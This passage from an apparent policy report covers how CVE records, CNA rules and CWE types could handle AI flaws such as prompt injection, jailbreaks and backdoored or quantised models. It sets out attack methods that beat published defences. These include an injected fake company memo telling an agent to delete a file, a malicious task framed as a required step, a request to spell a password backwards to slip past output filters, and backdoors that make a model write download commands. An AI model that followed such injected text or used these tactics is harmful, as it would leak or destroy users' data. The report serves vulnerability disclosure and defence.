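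(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If the true rate were above about 3%, the supplier would have got such a clean result less than one time in twenty. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from, say, 2%. If the rate is at the upper bound, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries will succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^100 = 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

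The upper bound on the attack's success rate falls slowly with more testing, to roughly 3/n after n clean trials. To show that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 5% chance of success, the supplier would need about 5,840 trials without a successful attack. Automated tests can do that for a chatbot, but it becomes expensive if each trial involves an agent working for an hour.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. If the supplier runs one email 100 times at a temperature of zero, those runs may amount to only one independent trial. Ten different emails run ten times each count as between 10 and 100 independent trials. The assumption can also lead the supplier to overestimate the danger from a careless attacker, because someone who keeps sending a phrase that a filter always blocks will never succeed.

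A competent attacker will change the phrase. She learns about the defence from each failure, so her later tries are likely to be better than her first. She can also use kinds of attack that the supplier never tested, to which the 3% bound does not apply. Limiting the number of tries may not help much, because she can often practise on her own account and send the victim only the version that works.

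### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by attacking each one with methods chosen to suit it. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In one method, a language model suggested changes to an attack, a program scored each new version against the defended system, and the best versions went into the next round. Another method used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

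The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On a selected set of tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while in every case at least one human participant succeeded.

Attacks from a fixed collection of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences. If the true rate were 1%, a supplier running 100 trials would see no successful attacks 37% of the time, and the defence would pass the test. The adaptive search broke both defences more than 95% of the time.

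These percentages describe attacks that the researchers had already refined, so they are not the chance that a stranger's first attempt will work. The researchers also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, sometimes let the attack use feedback such as a filter's confidence score, and did not try to measure how much each break would cost. A real attacker may have less help. Even so, the study shows that a low success rate for old attacks is poor evidence of safety against new ones.

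*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against indirect prompt injection, with success rates above 50% for each. Defences for agents that browse the web have had less testing against attacks tailored to them. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the developers of one such defence tested it with a fixed instruction aimed at it, and the developers of another did not consider tailored attacks.

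*PromptArmor* (2025) reports a more hopeful result, a filter that kept attack success low against a program that generates new attacks from feedback on earlier ones. But that test used only one automated method and no human attackers, and Nasr and colleagues did not include PromptArmor among the 12 defences they tested, so it would be premature to treat the filter as an exception.

### What each remedy removes

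A filter blocks inputs or outputs it recognises as dangerous, without changing the model. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% of the time against a fourth. One successful attack was a note saying that, under a new company policy, staff must log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. It reads like an office memo, so a filter strict enough to block it would probably block real memos too. Adding more filters did not solve the problem. Output filters have a similar weakness. If a model is told to spell a password backwards, a filter that looks for the password may miss it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

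Changing the system prompt is the quickest fix, but probably the weakest. The new prompt may block the reported wording by marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. These are the two defences against which attack success rates rose from about 1% to more than 95%. In the competition, people found 265 successful attacks against marking and 178 against repetition. One attack got around repetition by presenting the malicious task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could fulfil the user's request.

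Retraining changes how the model responds, so it can make known attacks fail without anyone listing forbidden phrases. But the study tested three trained defences and found that attacks adapted to one of them succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for fixed attacks. The other two defences failed in every case tested. Many of the successful attacks posed as instructions from the system's developer. Experience with image classifiers suggests that retraining works better if developers generate new attacks against the model throughout training, though only for the kinds of attack they include. Retraining can also bring back an old flaw, so the supplier has to repeat its earlier tests on the new weights.

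Reducing an email assistant's permissions limits what it can do when misled, and engineers can check the restriction by reading the application's code instead of running thousands of trials. The remedy fails if they overlook another way to send files out, such as attaching them to a calendar invitation, or if a customer turns the permission back on because the assistant has become less useful. Nasr and colleagues did not test this kind of remedy. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that the defences that keep working tend to rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from.

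Withdrawing the model from a hosted service removes the flaw, but also the model's other functions. The supplier still has to check the replacement, which may share the training data and the flaw. Withdrawal is much less effective for a model that people have downloaded, because their copies stay in use.

### When a record may say "fixed"

The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* do not specify how to test a fix. They refer to three statuses for a product: "affected", "unaffected" and "unknown". None of them describes a model whose failure rate has dropped from 14% to perhaps 1%. "Unknown" is for products that may be affected but that nobody has yet investigated properly, and this model has been investigated.

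If a fix proves incomplete, a CNA may treat the remaining weakness as a new vulnerability and assign it a new ID, or it may use the existing one. The rules recommend, but don't require, that CNAs correct materially incorrect information, which would include listing a version as fixed when it is still vulnerable. CNAs may consider the effort of updating the record and the record's age. In urgent cases, one of the organisations at the top of the CNA hierarchy can ask the programme's Secretariat to make a critical correction that the CNA has failed to make.

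These rules work well enough when someone can show that a fix is incomplete. If a flaw appears only some of the time, one successful attack after the update may mean that the fix never worked, that it lowered the success rate without reaching zero, or that the finder has discovered a different attack. The supplier can tell these apart only if it recorded the success rate before and after the update, under the same conditions.

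One option is a pass threshold, which would allow a flaw to be recorded as "fixed" after, for example, 6,000 clean trials. This would give customers a clear answer and suppliers a clear target. But the number of trials matters less than who designs the attacks, and a supplier that wants to pass can choose easy ones. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can never prove a defence robust; at best, it shows that a determined attempt to break the defence failed. A threshold would therefore have to require adaptive attacks, preferably by people outside the company who know how the defence works, and the result would still apply only to the model they tested.

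A "mitigated" status would describe many AI repairs more accurately. CERT/CC already distinguishes a fix from mitigation instructions, which suppliers can often provide as an interim solution. For AI flaws, the interim could last for years. But the word is vague enough that a supplier could use it after adding a single sentence to a system prompt. Customers who read that Microsoft had "fully mitigated" EchoLeak could not tell what had changed. The status would be useful only if the record or a linked advisory had to state the change, the test results and the date.

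The third option is to leave the record open, with no fixed version. The current rules allow this, and it avoids promising too much. But a scanner would keep raising the alert after every update, and administrators would learn to ignore it. The record would also look the same whether the supplier had cut the success rate from 14% to 0.1% or done nothing.

A record should probably say "fixed" only when the repair closes the attack route regardless of what the model writes. Removing a permission can meet that standard, and so can withdrawing a hosted model if its replacement doesn't have the flaw. If the repair is a new filter, a new system prompt or retraining, the record should say "mitigated", and only if the repair passes a demanding adaptive test.

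Until the record format has such a status, a CNA can list the updated version as affected and explain the improvement in the description, for example: "Version 2.3 reduces the risk; outside testers succeeded in 2 of 400 adaptive attempts on 4 May." It should not list version 2.3 as unaffected and mention the remaining risk only in the description, because the rules forbid a description that contradicts the rest of the record. For a hosted service without version numbers, the CNA has to use the date instead, and the supplier should repeat the test and update the record whenever it changes the model.

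## Who assigns the identifier, and how many to assign

The CNA that writes the record is often the supplier of the flawed product. This suits ordinary bugs, because the supplier has the source code and knows which releases contain the mistake. It also gives the supplier a say in whether its product gets a public vulnerability record. The CVE Program therefore has rules for when the supplier refuses or does not answer.

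### The supplier decides first

Anyone who wants an ID must first ask the CNA with the most appropriate scope, which has a "right of first refusal". If the flaw is already public, that CNA has 72 hours to respond. If it declines, does not reply or has already announced that it will not assign an ID, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. If the Root decides the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA or a CNA of last resort to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

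For a flaw that is still private, the next step depends on the supplier's reason for not assigning an ID. If the supplier denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, the requester must open a dispute. If the supplier accepts the vulnerability but does not want to assign an ID, a requester that is a CNA with a suitable scope may assign one or ask a CNA of last resort to do so. Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, the requester had to open a dispute in this case too. The new wording leaves it unclear whether an individual researcher can also skip the dispute.

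Under another rule from August 2026, a CNA loses its right of first refusal if people can request an ID only by accepting terms that restrict assigning and publishing it. For example, a company might lose this right if it accepts reports only through a bug bounty that forbids finders to publish anything.

Some requests go to research CNAs, which number flaws in other companies' products. The security company Wiz has a typical scope, described in the CVE Program's *Wiz Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* (2024). It covers Wiz's own products, plus any flaws Wiz discovers or hears about that are not in another CNA's scope. Several CNAs may have scopes this broad, and each may expect another to assign the ID. The CVE Program's minutes from November 2025 call this the "Spider-Man" effect, presumably after the cartoon in which identical Spider-Men point at each other. They also describe an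 experimental channel called Dibs, where CNAs agree on who will number a public flaw that has no ID. Dibs had apparently worked in more than ten cases by then.

### Four companies behind one chatbot

Suppose a hospital's booking chatbot tells one patient about another patient's appointment. One company trained the language model, a second fine-tuned it (trained it further) on medical conversations, a third built the booking application, and a fourth runs the model on its servers. The patient who notices the leak sees only the chatbot's answer, and any of the four companies could be at fault:

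- The application developer let the model choose whose appointments to look up.
- The hosting company mixed up two patients' conversations.
- The fine-tuner trained the model on real appointments, which it now repeats.
- The model maker released weights with a backdoor that makes the model ignore its instructions about privacy.

The patient will probably complain to the hospital, which will pass the report to the application developer. If the developer learns that the fault lies in another supplier's component, and both companies are CNAs, it must notify the supplier and let it decide first whether to assign an ID. This rule works well for software libraries, where the developer can usually find the mistake in the code, but it is harder to apply to a model's weights. The developer may sincerely blame the model, while the model maker replies, much as NVIDIA would, that the application should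 have checked the patient's identity. Both could then refuse to assign an ID, even though neither denies the leak.

The fine-tuner may be a single person who uploaded a file and has never heard of the CVE Program. A request for a CVE ID for a flaw in that file would go to a research CNA or a CNA of last resort. CNAs should make a good-faith effort to notify the supplier, but a CNA of last resort may skip this step to save effort if the supplier is not a CNA. The fine-tuner might then learn of the flaw from the published CVE record.

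Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. Separate reports make it more likely that everyone who can fix the flaw hears about it, but also that it receives duplicate CVE IDs. CNAs should ask requesters whether they have already sought an ID elsewhere, and finders can help by listing the other recipients in each report.

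The quickest way to settle responsibility in the hospital case is to ask who could make a change that stops the leak regardless of the model's output. If the application can check the patient's login before it looks up an appointment, the developer should get the ID, even if the model's output was also faulty. If the model is repeating appointments from its training data, a login check won't help, and the fine-tuned model is the better product to name.

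### What the AI suppliers will number

OpenAI published its assignment policy on 20 November 2025. The company generally assigns an ID for a vulnerability in software that it distributes, but generally does not reserve one for a "server-side" issue, meaning a flaw on its own machines. The flaw must also be exploitable and important. Misconfigurations, informational findings and fixes that only add another layer of defence get no ID. The policy covers only flaws found outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes, so OpenAI does not commit to assigning IDs for flaws that its own engineers find in their routine work.

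Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other reports about a model's behaviour or content go through separate safety channels, but OpenAI does not list prompt injection among these excluded reports. A flaw could qualify for an ID if a hidden instruction in a document made an OpenAI program on someone's laptop send that person's files to a stranger, but generally not if the same instruction made ChatGPT send out files stored on OpenAI's servers. This probably explains why the ChatGPT leaks that Keller complained about had no IDs.

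OpenAI may not always make the final decision on whether to assign an ID. If a CNA announces in advance that it will not assign one, the decision passes to a Root once the flaw is public. OpenAI's policy on server-side issues looks much like such an announcement, although the word "generally" leaves some doubt. The decision could also pass to a Root if OpenAI responds too slowly. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days, so a report about a public flaw that arrives on Friday might get its first reply on Wednesday, after the 72 hours have run out.

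Microsoft has been more willing to number flaws in hosted products, as its two Copilot records show.

Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Its reported scope is vulnerabilities in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Callahan links the appointment to the thousands of bugs that Anthropic's models have found in other people's software, but the reported scope would not let Anthropic assign CVE IDs to those bugs unless it also maintains or distributes the software. The scope does appear to include hosted services, but a CNA chooses which flaws within its scope receive IDs. OpenAI, for example, is a CNA for its "products and services", but its policy excludes most flaws in the services from receiving IDs.

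There is less evidence on Google. An archived CVE Program list gives the scope of Google's Android team as Android issues, plus flaws the team discovers in third-party software that no other CNA covers. That old entry gives no guidance on Google's hosted AI models, but it shows that a supplier can also assign identifiers to flaws it finds in other suppliers' products.

### When the customer has nothing to install

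Practical considerations support OpenAI's approach. A hosted chatbot has no installed version for a scanner to check, and an administrator who hears about a flaw that the supplier fixed last week has nothing left to fix. If suppliers assigned an identifier to every fix in a service that changes daily, they would spend a lot of time writing records that few people could use. A supplier that assigned identifiers conscientiously might also look less safe than a competitor that assigned none.

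But customers may have work to do even without an update to install. Copilot was vulnerable to EchoLeak from at least January to May 2025. A company that used it then might want to search its old email for the attack, change any passwords in the exposed files or warn the people whose data was there. It can also use the ID to ask Microsoft which flaw a later repair addresses. Microsoft told customers they didn't need to do anything, but a bank with confidential files in Copilot could reasonably want to check for itself.

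The tag for exclusively hosted services weakens the objection about noise, because scanners can leave tagged records out of their alerts while researchers and buyers can still search them. Suppliers can also explicitly include hosted products in their scope. For example, a newsletter from the CVE Program (2025) lists Commvault, whose scope covers its "SaaS and software products" (SaaS is software that the supplier runs for its customers).

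A hosted flaw should get an ID if customers have something to check, change or decide. This fits the CVE Program's rule about flaws that require other parties to act or assess their risk. OpenAI's general exclusion of server-side issues is also hard to reconcile with the programme's ban on refusing an ID solely because of the technology, which covers cloud products as well as AI. A flaw that OpenAI repairs before anyone could have exploited it is different, because customers have no past exposure to investigate. Often only the supplier has the logs that show whether customers were exposed.

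### The pilot for AI companies that find other people's bugs

In April 2026, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. A disclosure expert at the European Union's cybersecurity agency told the magazine he would welcome them as CNAs. Both were discussing companies whose models find bugs in ordinary software. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 such findings to the maintainers of other projects (Anthropic, 2026).

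The CVE Program's Frontier AI Researcher CNA pilot would let companies like this number the flaws they find. It has an initial term of six months, after which the programme will review the results, risks and workload and may extend, change or end it. Before assigning an ID, a participant has to make three checks:

1. Is the supplier a CNA, or does the programme's partner list name it under another CNA? If so, the participant must not assign an ID.
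2. Does the product's security policy name a different CNA? If so, the participant must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
3. Does the supplier know that it can choose any CNA? The participant must explain this when it reports the flaw. If the supplier is not a CNA and no other CNA has acted after 72 hours, the participant can assign the ID and publish the record.

The 72 hours probably limit the wait for another CNA, and the repair can take longer. Three days is very little time for a volunteer maintainer to prepare a fix, and participants must also follow a documented disclosure process for medium- and high-severity flaws and minimise the time users are exposed without a fix.

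The pilot changes little for flaws in AI systems. A participant could assign an identifier to a bug in a small open-source agent framework whose maintainer is not a CNA, but not to a flaw in ChatGPT, because OpenAI is a CNA and its policy would still apply. Hosted products also fit the pilot badly, since participants must identify each product by its repository or download. A downloadable model would meet that condition, but participants get no guidance on which of a model's behaviours count as vulnerabilities.

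One sentence in the pilot document directs research towards widely used "frontier labs' products and applications", which could mean the AI companies' own products. This is probably loose wording, because the three checks make sense only for products from other suppliers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states its scope more clearly. It covers flaws that Anthropic discovers in other people's software, while reports that outsiders send to Anthropic generally fall under the company's responsible disclosure policy.

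Under the pilot's requirements, participants should not assign an ID if untrusted input can reach the flaw only in an installation that is unsupported or has no real security relevance. This test would be worth applying to AI flaws too. A finder can make almost any agent look dangerous by giving it permissions that no sensible operator would grant, and a CNA could use the test to set such reports aside.

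### One backdoor in 44 products

If a CNA is unsure whether two flaws are independently fixable, it should assign them a single ID. When a flaw affects several products, those that share the vulnerable code must share one ID. The CNA should assign separate IDs if the products do not share the code or if it cannot tell whether they do.

Both kinds of uncertainty arise with fine-tuned models. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and add a small extra file, so the resulting model clearly contains the original. Others adjust every weight slightly, so the new file may share almost no numbers with the old one. Whether that model contains the original is debatable, because the flaw may have survived the changes and the CNA rules do not define "code" in a way that settles the question.

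Suppose a supplier unknowingly releases a base model with a backdoor like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which makes the model write a command that downloads an attacker's program. Other people have published 40 fine-tuned versions of the model. Three applications use the base model or one of these versions, and run the commands it writes without asking for approval. There are 44 products in total, and a CNA could justify three different numbers of identifiers for them.

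If the fine-tuned models share the base model's vulnerable "code", they must share its ID. Defenders then have one number to search for and one advisory to read, and they can see that the problems have the same origin. But the record helps them only if it lists the fine-tuned model they use. Someone has to find all 40 fine-tuned models and test them, since the backdoor may not have survived in every one. The CNA can mark untested models "unknown", which at least warns their users. Anyone whose fine-tuned model is affected has to start again from clean weights.

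The CNA might instead assign 41 IDs, one for each set of weights, because it decides that each is a separate product or cannot tell whether they share code. A defender whose model has its own record can see whether that model is affected and whether its maker has replaced it. But if her company uses ten of the models, she gets ten alerts for one problem, and she may investigate it ten times unless the records refer to each other. A CNA of last resort might have to write most of the records, since few people who fine-tune a model are likely to be CNAs. The list would also be out of date as soon as somebody published another version.

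A CNA that sees the missing approval step as the vulnerability would assign **three IDs**, one for each application. The rule on products that use another product's functionality supports this if an application can use the model securely. This option is the simplest for defenders, who can install an update and confirm it with a scanner. But it doesn't help a company that runs one of the models with its own scripts. The backdoor would also have no ID of its own, so the developer of a fourth application might choose the same model without learning about the danger.

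The flaw in the weights and the missing approval step are arguably separate vulnerabilities. Each can be fixed without fixing the other, and an application that runs any command a model writes would be unsafe even with a clean model. That would mean four IDs, one for the backdoor and one for each of the three applications. If the applications had all copied their approval code from the same library, one ID would cover that mistake and the total would be two.

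Assigning one ID for the backdoor is also easier to correct. If some of the fine-tuned models turn out to have a different flaw, the CNA can split the record and add new IDs. A CNA that assigns 41 IDs and then decides they all cover the same vulnerability has to reject 40 published records, and everyone who filed work under those IDs has to move it.

The remaining difficulty is keeping a single record accurate for dozens of products. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot prompted by a similar problem. A product that includes a flawed component may not be affected in the same way as the component itself, because its configuration or use may differ. The pilot explores how supplier CNAs can add information about these differences to CVE Records. The developer of one of the three applications could then explain in the record that its approval step blocks the attack. The 40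 fine-tuners could not add information about their models unless they became CNAs, so somebody else would still have to test those models.

### When the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability

CNAs should normally agree with a supplier that admits a vulnerability, but no rule requires them to agree with a supplier that denies one. Under an earlier version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, the CNA considers the reasons for the dispute and either updates the record or leaves it alone. A party that disagrees with the outcome can go to the next level of Roots, and the Council of Roots may eventually intervene. If the dispute is valid but the CNA will not change the record, a CNA of last resort adds the "disputed" tag.

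A supplier can lose a dispute over whether a flaw is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's minutes describe a case in which one CNA reported a flaw to a supplier's CNA on behalf of a researcher, and the two CNAs disagreed about whether it qualified. The reporting CNA took the matter to MITRE and eventually published the record itself. Finders can also challenge a refusal by a small project. A developer posting as bagder shared a notice from MITRE that a reporter had escalated after the curl project, which is a CNA, decided that a flaw did not deserve an ID.

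A supplier that objects to records from several CNAs has to approach each one separately. For example, VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, only handles disputes about its own records and refers others to the responsible CNA or that CNA's Root.

A CVE record can be rejected after it is published. On 6 April 2026 VulnCheck published CVE-2026-35022 for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the original text, copied in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026), Claude Code passed certain authentication settings to the operating system without checking them, so an attacker who could influence those settings could run commands and steal credentials. VulnCheck rejected the ID on 29 May. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026), Anthropic's help text documents the behaviour and warns people to use the program's non-interactive mode only in trusted directories.

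Two neighbouring records had the same outcome. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026), the reason for the first was that an attacker would already need control of the computer's environment variables, which is roughly equivalent to being able to run code. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026), the reason for the second was that normal use of Claude Code cannot trigger the faulty code. Both reasons are conventional, since neither flaw, as described, gives an attacker new access.

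The reason for rejecting CVE-2026-35022 is more debatable. The rules had long advised CNAs not to count an authorised user's well-documented choice when running a program as a vulnerability. But a developer may set up the non-interactive mode once, in an automated system that later processes strangers' contributions, and forget the warning. The same reasoning could excuse many AI flaws. If a supplier could avoid an ID by writing in its manual that an assistant "may follow instructions in documents", customers would lose the record of the flaw without becoming any safer. A CNA should ask whether users could realistically heed the warning and still use the product for its advertised purpose. Users can usually avoid running a coding agent in an untrusted directory, but an email assistant is of little use if it can't read email from strangers.

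A rejected ID can still appear with a severity rating. Tenable's page for CVE-2026-35020 shows the rejection next to a "high" rating and a severity score of 8.4, while CERT.hr gives the neighbouring ID a score of 0. A customer who reads only the rating could waste time on a flaw whose ID the CNA has withdrawn.

Such withdrawals are rare. *All American CVE Rejects*, by the security company runZero, appears to cover 2025 and counts only 85 records that CNAs rejected after publishing them. Of the published records tagged "disputed", only 18 were later rejected, and about 85% kept the tag. The CVE Program's Board has acknowledged that permanently disputed records remain a problem, and members have suggested a federated approach to resolving disputes.

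AI flaws may add to that group, because the parties can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it was a vulnerability, and more testing will not settle that. The explanation that must accompany the tag should therefore make clear whether the supplier cannot reproduce a leak, or can reproduce it but considers it expected behaviour. In the second case, a customer with confidential data has good reason to take the record seriously.

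## Recording the affected model, the type of weakness and the severity

Once a CNA decides to assign an ID, it has to fill in the record. Scanners match the affected product, analysts group flaws by type of weakness, and administrators often use the severity score to decide what to fix first. All three fields are harder to fill in for a model than for a program.

### Why product names and version ranges fit models badly

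A scanner can reliably match an installed product to a record only if each name always refers to the same product and the versions are ordered, so that "before 2.53.0" has a clear meaning.

Affected versions can be hard to record correctly even for ordinary AI software. CVE-2026-123653 is a prompt injection flaw in DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI program. GCVE's copy of the record lists 53 affected versions, from 2.0 to 2.52.0, and gives 2.53.0 as the fix. VulDB wrote the record after receiving a submission whose title names version 1.17.8, but the list includes no 1.x releases. A scanner might therefore miss the version that the finder apparently tested. VulDB could correct the list, because the program has numbered releases that somebody can check.

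A hosted model may have no version numbers. A customer's logs may show only an alias, such as "assistant-latest", that the supplier points to a new model every few weeks. If the supplier moved customers to the new model on different days, the dates in a record are approximate.

Downloadable models usually sit in a repository on a site such as Hugging Face. Each change has a commit identifier, a long string of letters and digits that doesn't show which of two commits came first, so a tool needs the repository's history to put them in order. When developers train a better model, they often give it a new name and a new repository, so a scanner treats it as a separate product rather than the next version.

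People also make modified copies of models. They fine-tune them, quantise them (store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer), or merge them, for instance by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions. Each copy may have its own name, uploader and version numbering. CPE has no field for recording which model a copy was derived from, so a scanner can't use the original's entry to identify the copies.

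CPE can separate editions of one supplier's product. GitLab's record for CVE-2024-3303, the prompt injection that exposed a private issue, used a general CPE name for GitLab. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025), a page in a database that tracks changes to CVE Records, shows that the NVD's CPE name specified the Enterprise edition in August 2025. A supplier could put "4-bit" in the same field to mark a quantised model, but other people would have to know to look there.

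A CNA also can't assume that a copy has the same flaws as the original. Fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor or leave it in place, and quantisation can even make one appear. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved normally at full precision but harmfully once quantised. A record that listed only the full-precision file would not have covered the harmful version.

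### PURLs, file hashes and bills of materials

A PURL uses the name under which a package is already distributed, so nobody has to wait for NIST to add a model to a dictionary. The scheme has a type for Hugging Face models. A PURL for an invented model might begin with `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/river-8b`, followed by a commit identifier as the version. This identifies the exact revision that a developer downloaded. A PURL can't identify a hosted model without a public repository, and a copy of the same file uploaded under another account has a different PURL.

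The CVE Program was already working on PURLs in April 2025, when its Quality Working Group was drafting a change to the part of the record that lists affected products and planned to compare it with a prototype that used a separate section. At the end of May, according to the CVE Program, the group had not yet discussed MITRE's proposals for PURLs and for another identifier, Omnibox. Version 5.2 of the record format appears to have a field for PURLs, but CNAs don't have to use it. VulDB's record for DeepSeek-Reasonix has a CPE name but no PURL. VulnCheck's record for CVE-2026-126767, a flaw in the monitoring product OpsTree REMS, uses version 5.2 and has neither.

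A file hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so a hash can identify a copy uploaded under another account. But quantising the weights or saving them in a different format changes the hash. Large models also come in several files, each with its own hash. A matching hash is therefore good evidence that a user has an affected file, but the lack of a match is very weak evidence that her model is unaffected.

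An AI bill of materials lists what went into a system, including its models and datasets. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, can both describe these. CycloneDX can also record a component's ancestors, which CPE names, PURLs and hashes do not. If a company knows that its medical chatbot descends from River-8B, it can act on a warning about River-8B even if nobody has listed the chatbot's own model as affected. This depends on someone declaring the ancestry honestly and completely, and a hobbyist who merges five models may forget some of them.

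For a downloadable model, a PURL seems the best main identifier because it is precise and anyone can construct it. Hashes can confirm a match, and a bill of materials can be used to find derivatives. Outsiders have none of these for a hosted service, so the record has to identify it by the product's name, dates and the hosted-service tag.

### An entry for one model and its copies

Suppose Example Lab discovers that the first release of River-8B contains a backdoor, and that a CNA assigns one ID to cover the model and its derivatives. The affected-product part of the record could look like this:

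| Copy | PURL, without the version | Revision | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/river-8b` | `3f9c…` | Affected | Example Lab reproduced the backdoor |
| Replacement release | `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/river-8b` | `b71e…` | Unaffected | Example Lab trained new weights without the poisoned data |
| 4-bit copy | `pkg:huggingface/smallmodels/river-8b-4bit` | `90ad…` | Affected | A researcher triggered the backdoor in this copy |
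| Medical fine-tune | `pkg:huggingface/clinic-ai/river-8b-med` | `c552…` | Unknown | It descends from `3f9c…`, and nobody has tested it |
| Merge with another model | `pkg:huggingface/mixer/river-delta` | `17e0…` | Unknown | Its maker names River-8B as an ancestor, without a revision |

The record format has no obvious place for the reasons in the last column, so the CNA would put them in the description or a linked advisory, along with the hashes of the affected files. The description should also warn that other models derived from revision `3f9c…` may be affected, because somebody may publish another one at any time.

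The default status applies to any version that the entry doesn't list. VulnCheck's record for OpsTree REMS uses "unaffected", which suits a program whose supplier knows in which versions the fault begins and ends. For a model's repository, "unknown" is safer unless the supplier has tested every revision. It will lead to some needless checks, but a scanner could report "may contain the affected model" instead of a confirmed vulnerability.

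### What the weakness types cover

CWE has only a few entries written for AI. In April 2026 CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* gathered 17 of the list's 944 weaknesses into one view. Thirteen of them are general mistakes that also turn up in AI products, such as deserialization of untrusted data and missing authorization. One, execution with unnecessary privileges, now has "Excessive Agency" as an alternative name. The other four are specific to AI:

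- **CWE-1039** covers a recognition system that does not properly detect or handle inputs altered to make it see the wrong thing. A doctored stop sign is an example.
- **CWE-1426** covers a product that uses a generative model and fails to check the output against its security, content or privacy policy. An application that runs whatever command a model writes would fit.
- **CWE-1427** covers prompts built from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions.
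- **CWE-1434** covers generation settings that produce "an unacceptably high rate of erroneous or unexpected outputs". Too high a temperature could be one cause. The entry's definition gives no acceptable rate.

CWE-1039 is older than CWE-1426 and CWE-1427. Cisco, some of whose staff help lead CWE's AI working group, reports that CWE revised CWE-1039 as an AI weakness in July 2024 and added CWE-1426 at the same time. CWE added CWE-1427 later that year, in version 4.16.

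An analyst can often justify more than one weakness type. In EchoLeak, Copilot put a stranger's email into a prompt, which suggests CWE-1427, and then displayed an answer containing a link that leaked data, which suggests CWE-1426. The types are supposed to name root causes, so it makes sense to choose the one that matches the repair. If the supplier fixed the output filter, CWE-1426 describes the mistake better.

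Before assigning CWE-1427, a CNA should make sure that the weakness involves improper neutralization while the product generates the prompt, according to the mapping notes that GCVE reproduces. Under these notes, a different type may be needed if the main concern is a jailbreak, sensitive information that the product put into the prompt by accident, or a prompt built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, as may be the case with indirect prompt injection.

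This is awkward because indirect injection is the kind that most clearly crosses a security boundary. The notes are also hard to reconcile with the entry's longer description, under which outside sources such as Wikipedia should be treated as potentially malicious when an application puts them into prompts. VulDB avoided the difficulty for DeepSeek-Reasonix by listing both CWE-1427 and CWE-349 (accepting untrusted data together with trusted data). CWE-1427 most clearly covers one of the mildest forms of prompt injection, the kind found in OpsTree REMS. A logged-in user tells the chat assistant to ignore its rules, and it prints its hidden instructions.

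In a note to the 2026 view, CWE acknowledges that people still find it hard to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible, partly because so much research concentrates on the attacks. But it considers the lack of separation between instructions and data less fundamental than AI specialists tend to think. CWE describes weaknesses as insecure behaviour, so it doesn't matter much whether the behaviour comes from code, configuration or training data. It adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from mistakes found in most kinds of software. Amazon classified its agent-memory flaw as an access-control problem, which is consistent with this position.

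People can also disagree about whether they know enough to choose a type. GitLab filed CVE-2024-3303 under CWE-1427, while NVD's *CVE-2024-3303 Detail* (2025) lists NIST's classification as "Insufficient Information". This may be because one of GitLab's two links requires permission to open. The description includes the term "prompt injection", but not how the hostile text reached the model or what GitLab changed. An analyst needs one of those details to identify a cause.

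None of the 17 weaknesses in the April 2026 view specifically covers poisoned training data, a backdoor in a model's weights, the copying of a model through queries or the release of memorised data. A CNA can use a more general type instead. CWE-506, embedded malicious code, comes close to describing a planted backdoor, although the weights contain no malicious code in the usual sense. CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, would cover the release of a memorised password, but CWE discourages its use for individual vulnerabilities because it describes the result, not the mistake that caused it. Jailbreaks also have no entry of their own, which seems reasonable when a jailbreak only produces a forbidden answer. When it does more, a missing permission check is usually the better description.

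CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 on 28 October 2026. The new version added 16 weaknesses, including one for mismatches between simulated and finished hardware, and it allows entries to refer to phases of AI development. CWE-1427 now states that the weakness can arise during training that does not account for malicious input. These phases could eventually help describe poisoning, because an entry could record the stage at which the mistake happened and how to detect it there. Tools that still use the older data format may receive the added detail only as notes.

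### The proposal to tag AI records

A tag could help people find AI flaws regardless of which weakness type the CNA chose. The AI Working Group proposed such tags in 2025. Because the proposal could have changed the record format, the group planned to brief the Quality Working Group in mid-May. On 28 May, according to the CVE Program's minutes, the two groups were still arranging a joint session to define the tags.

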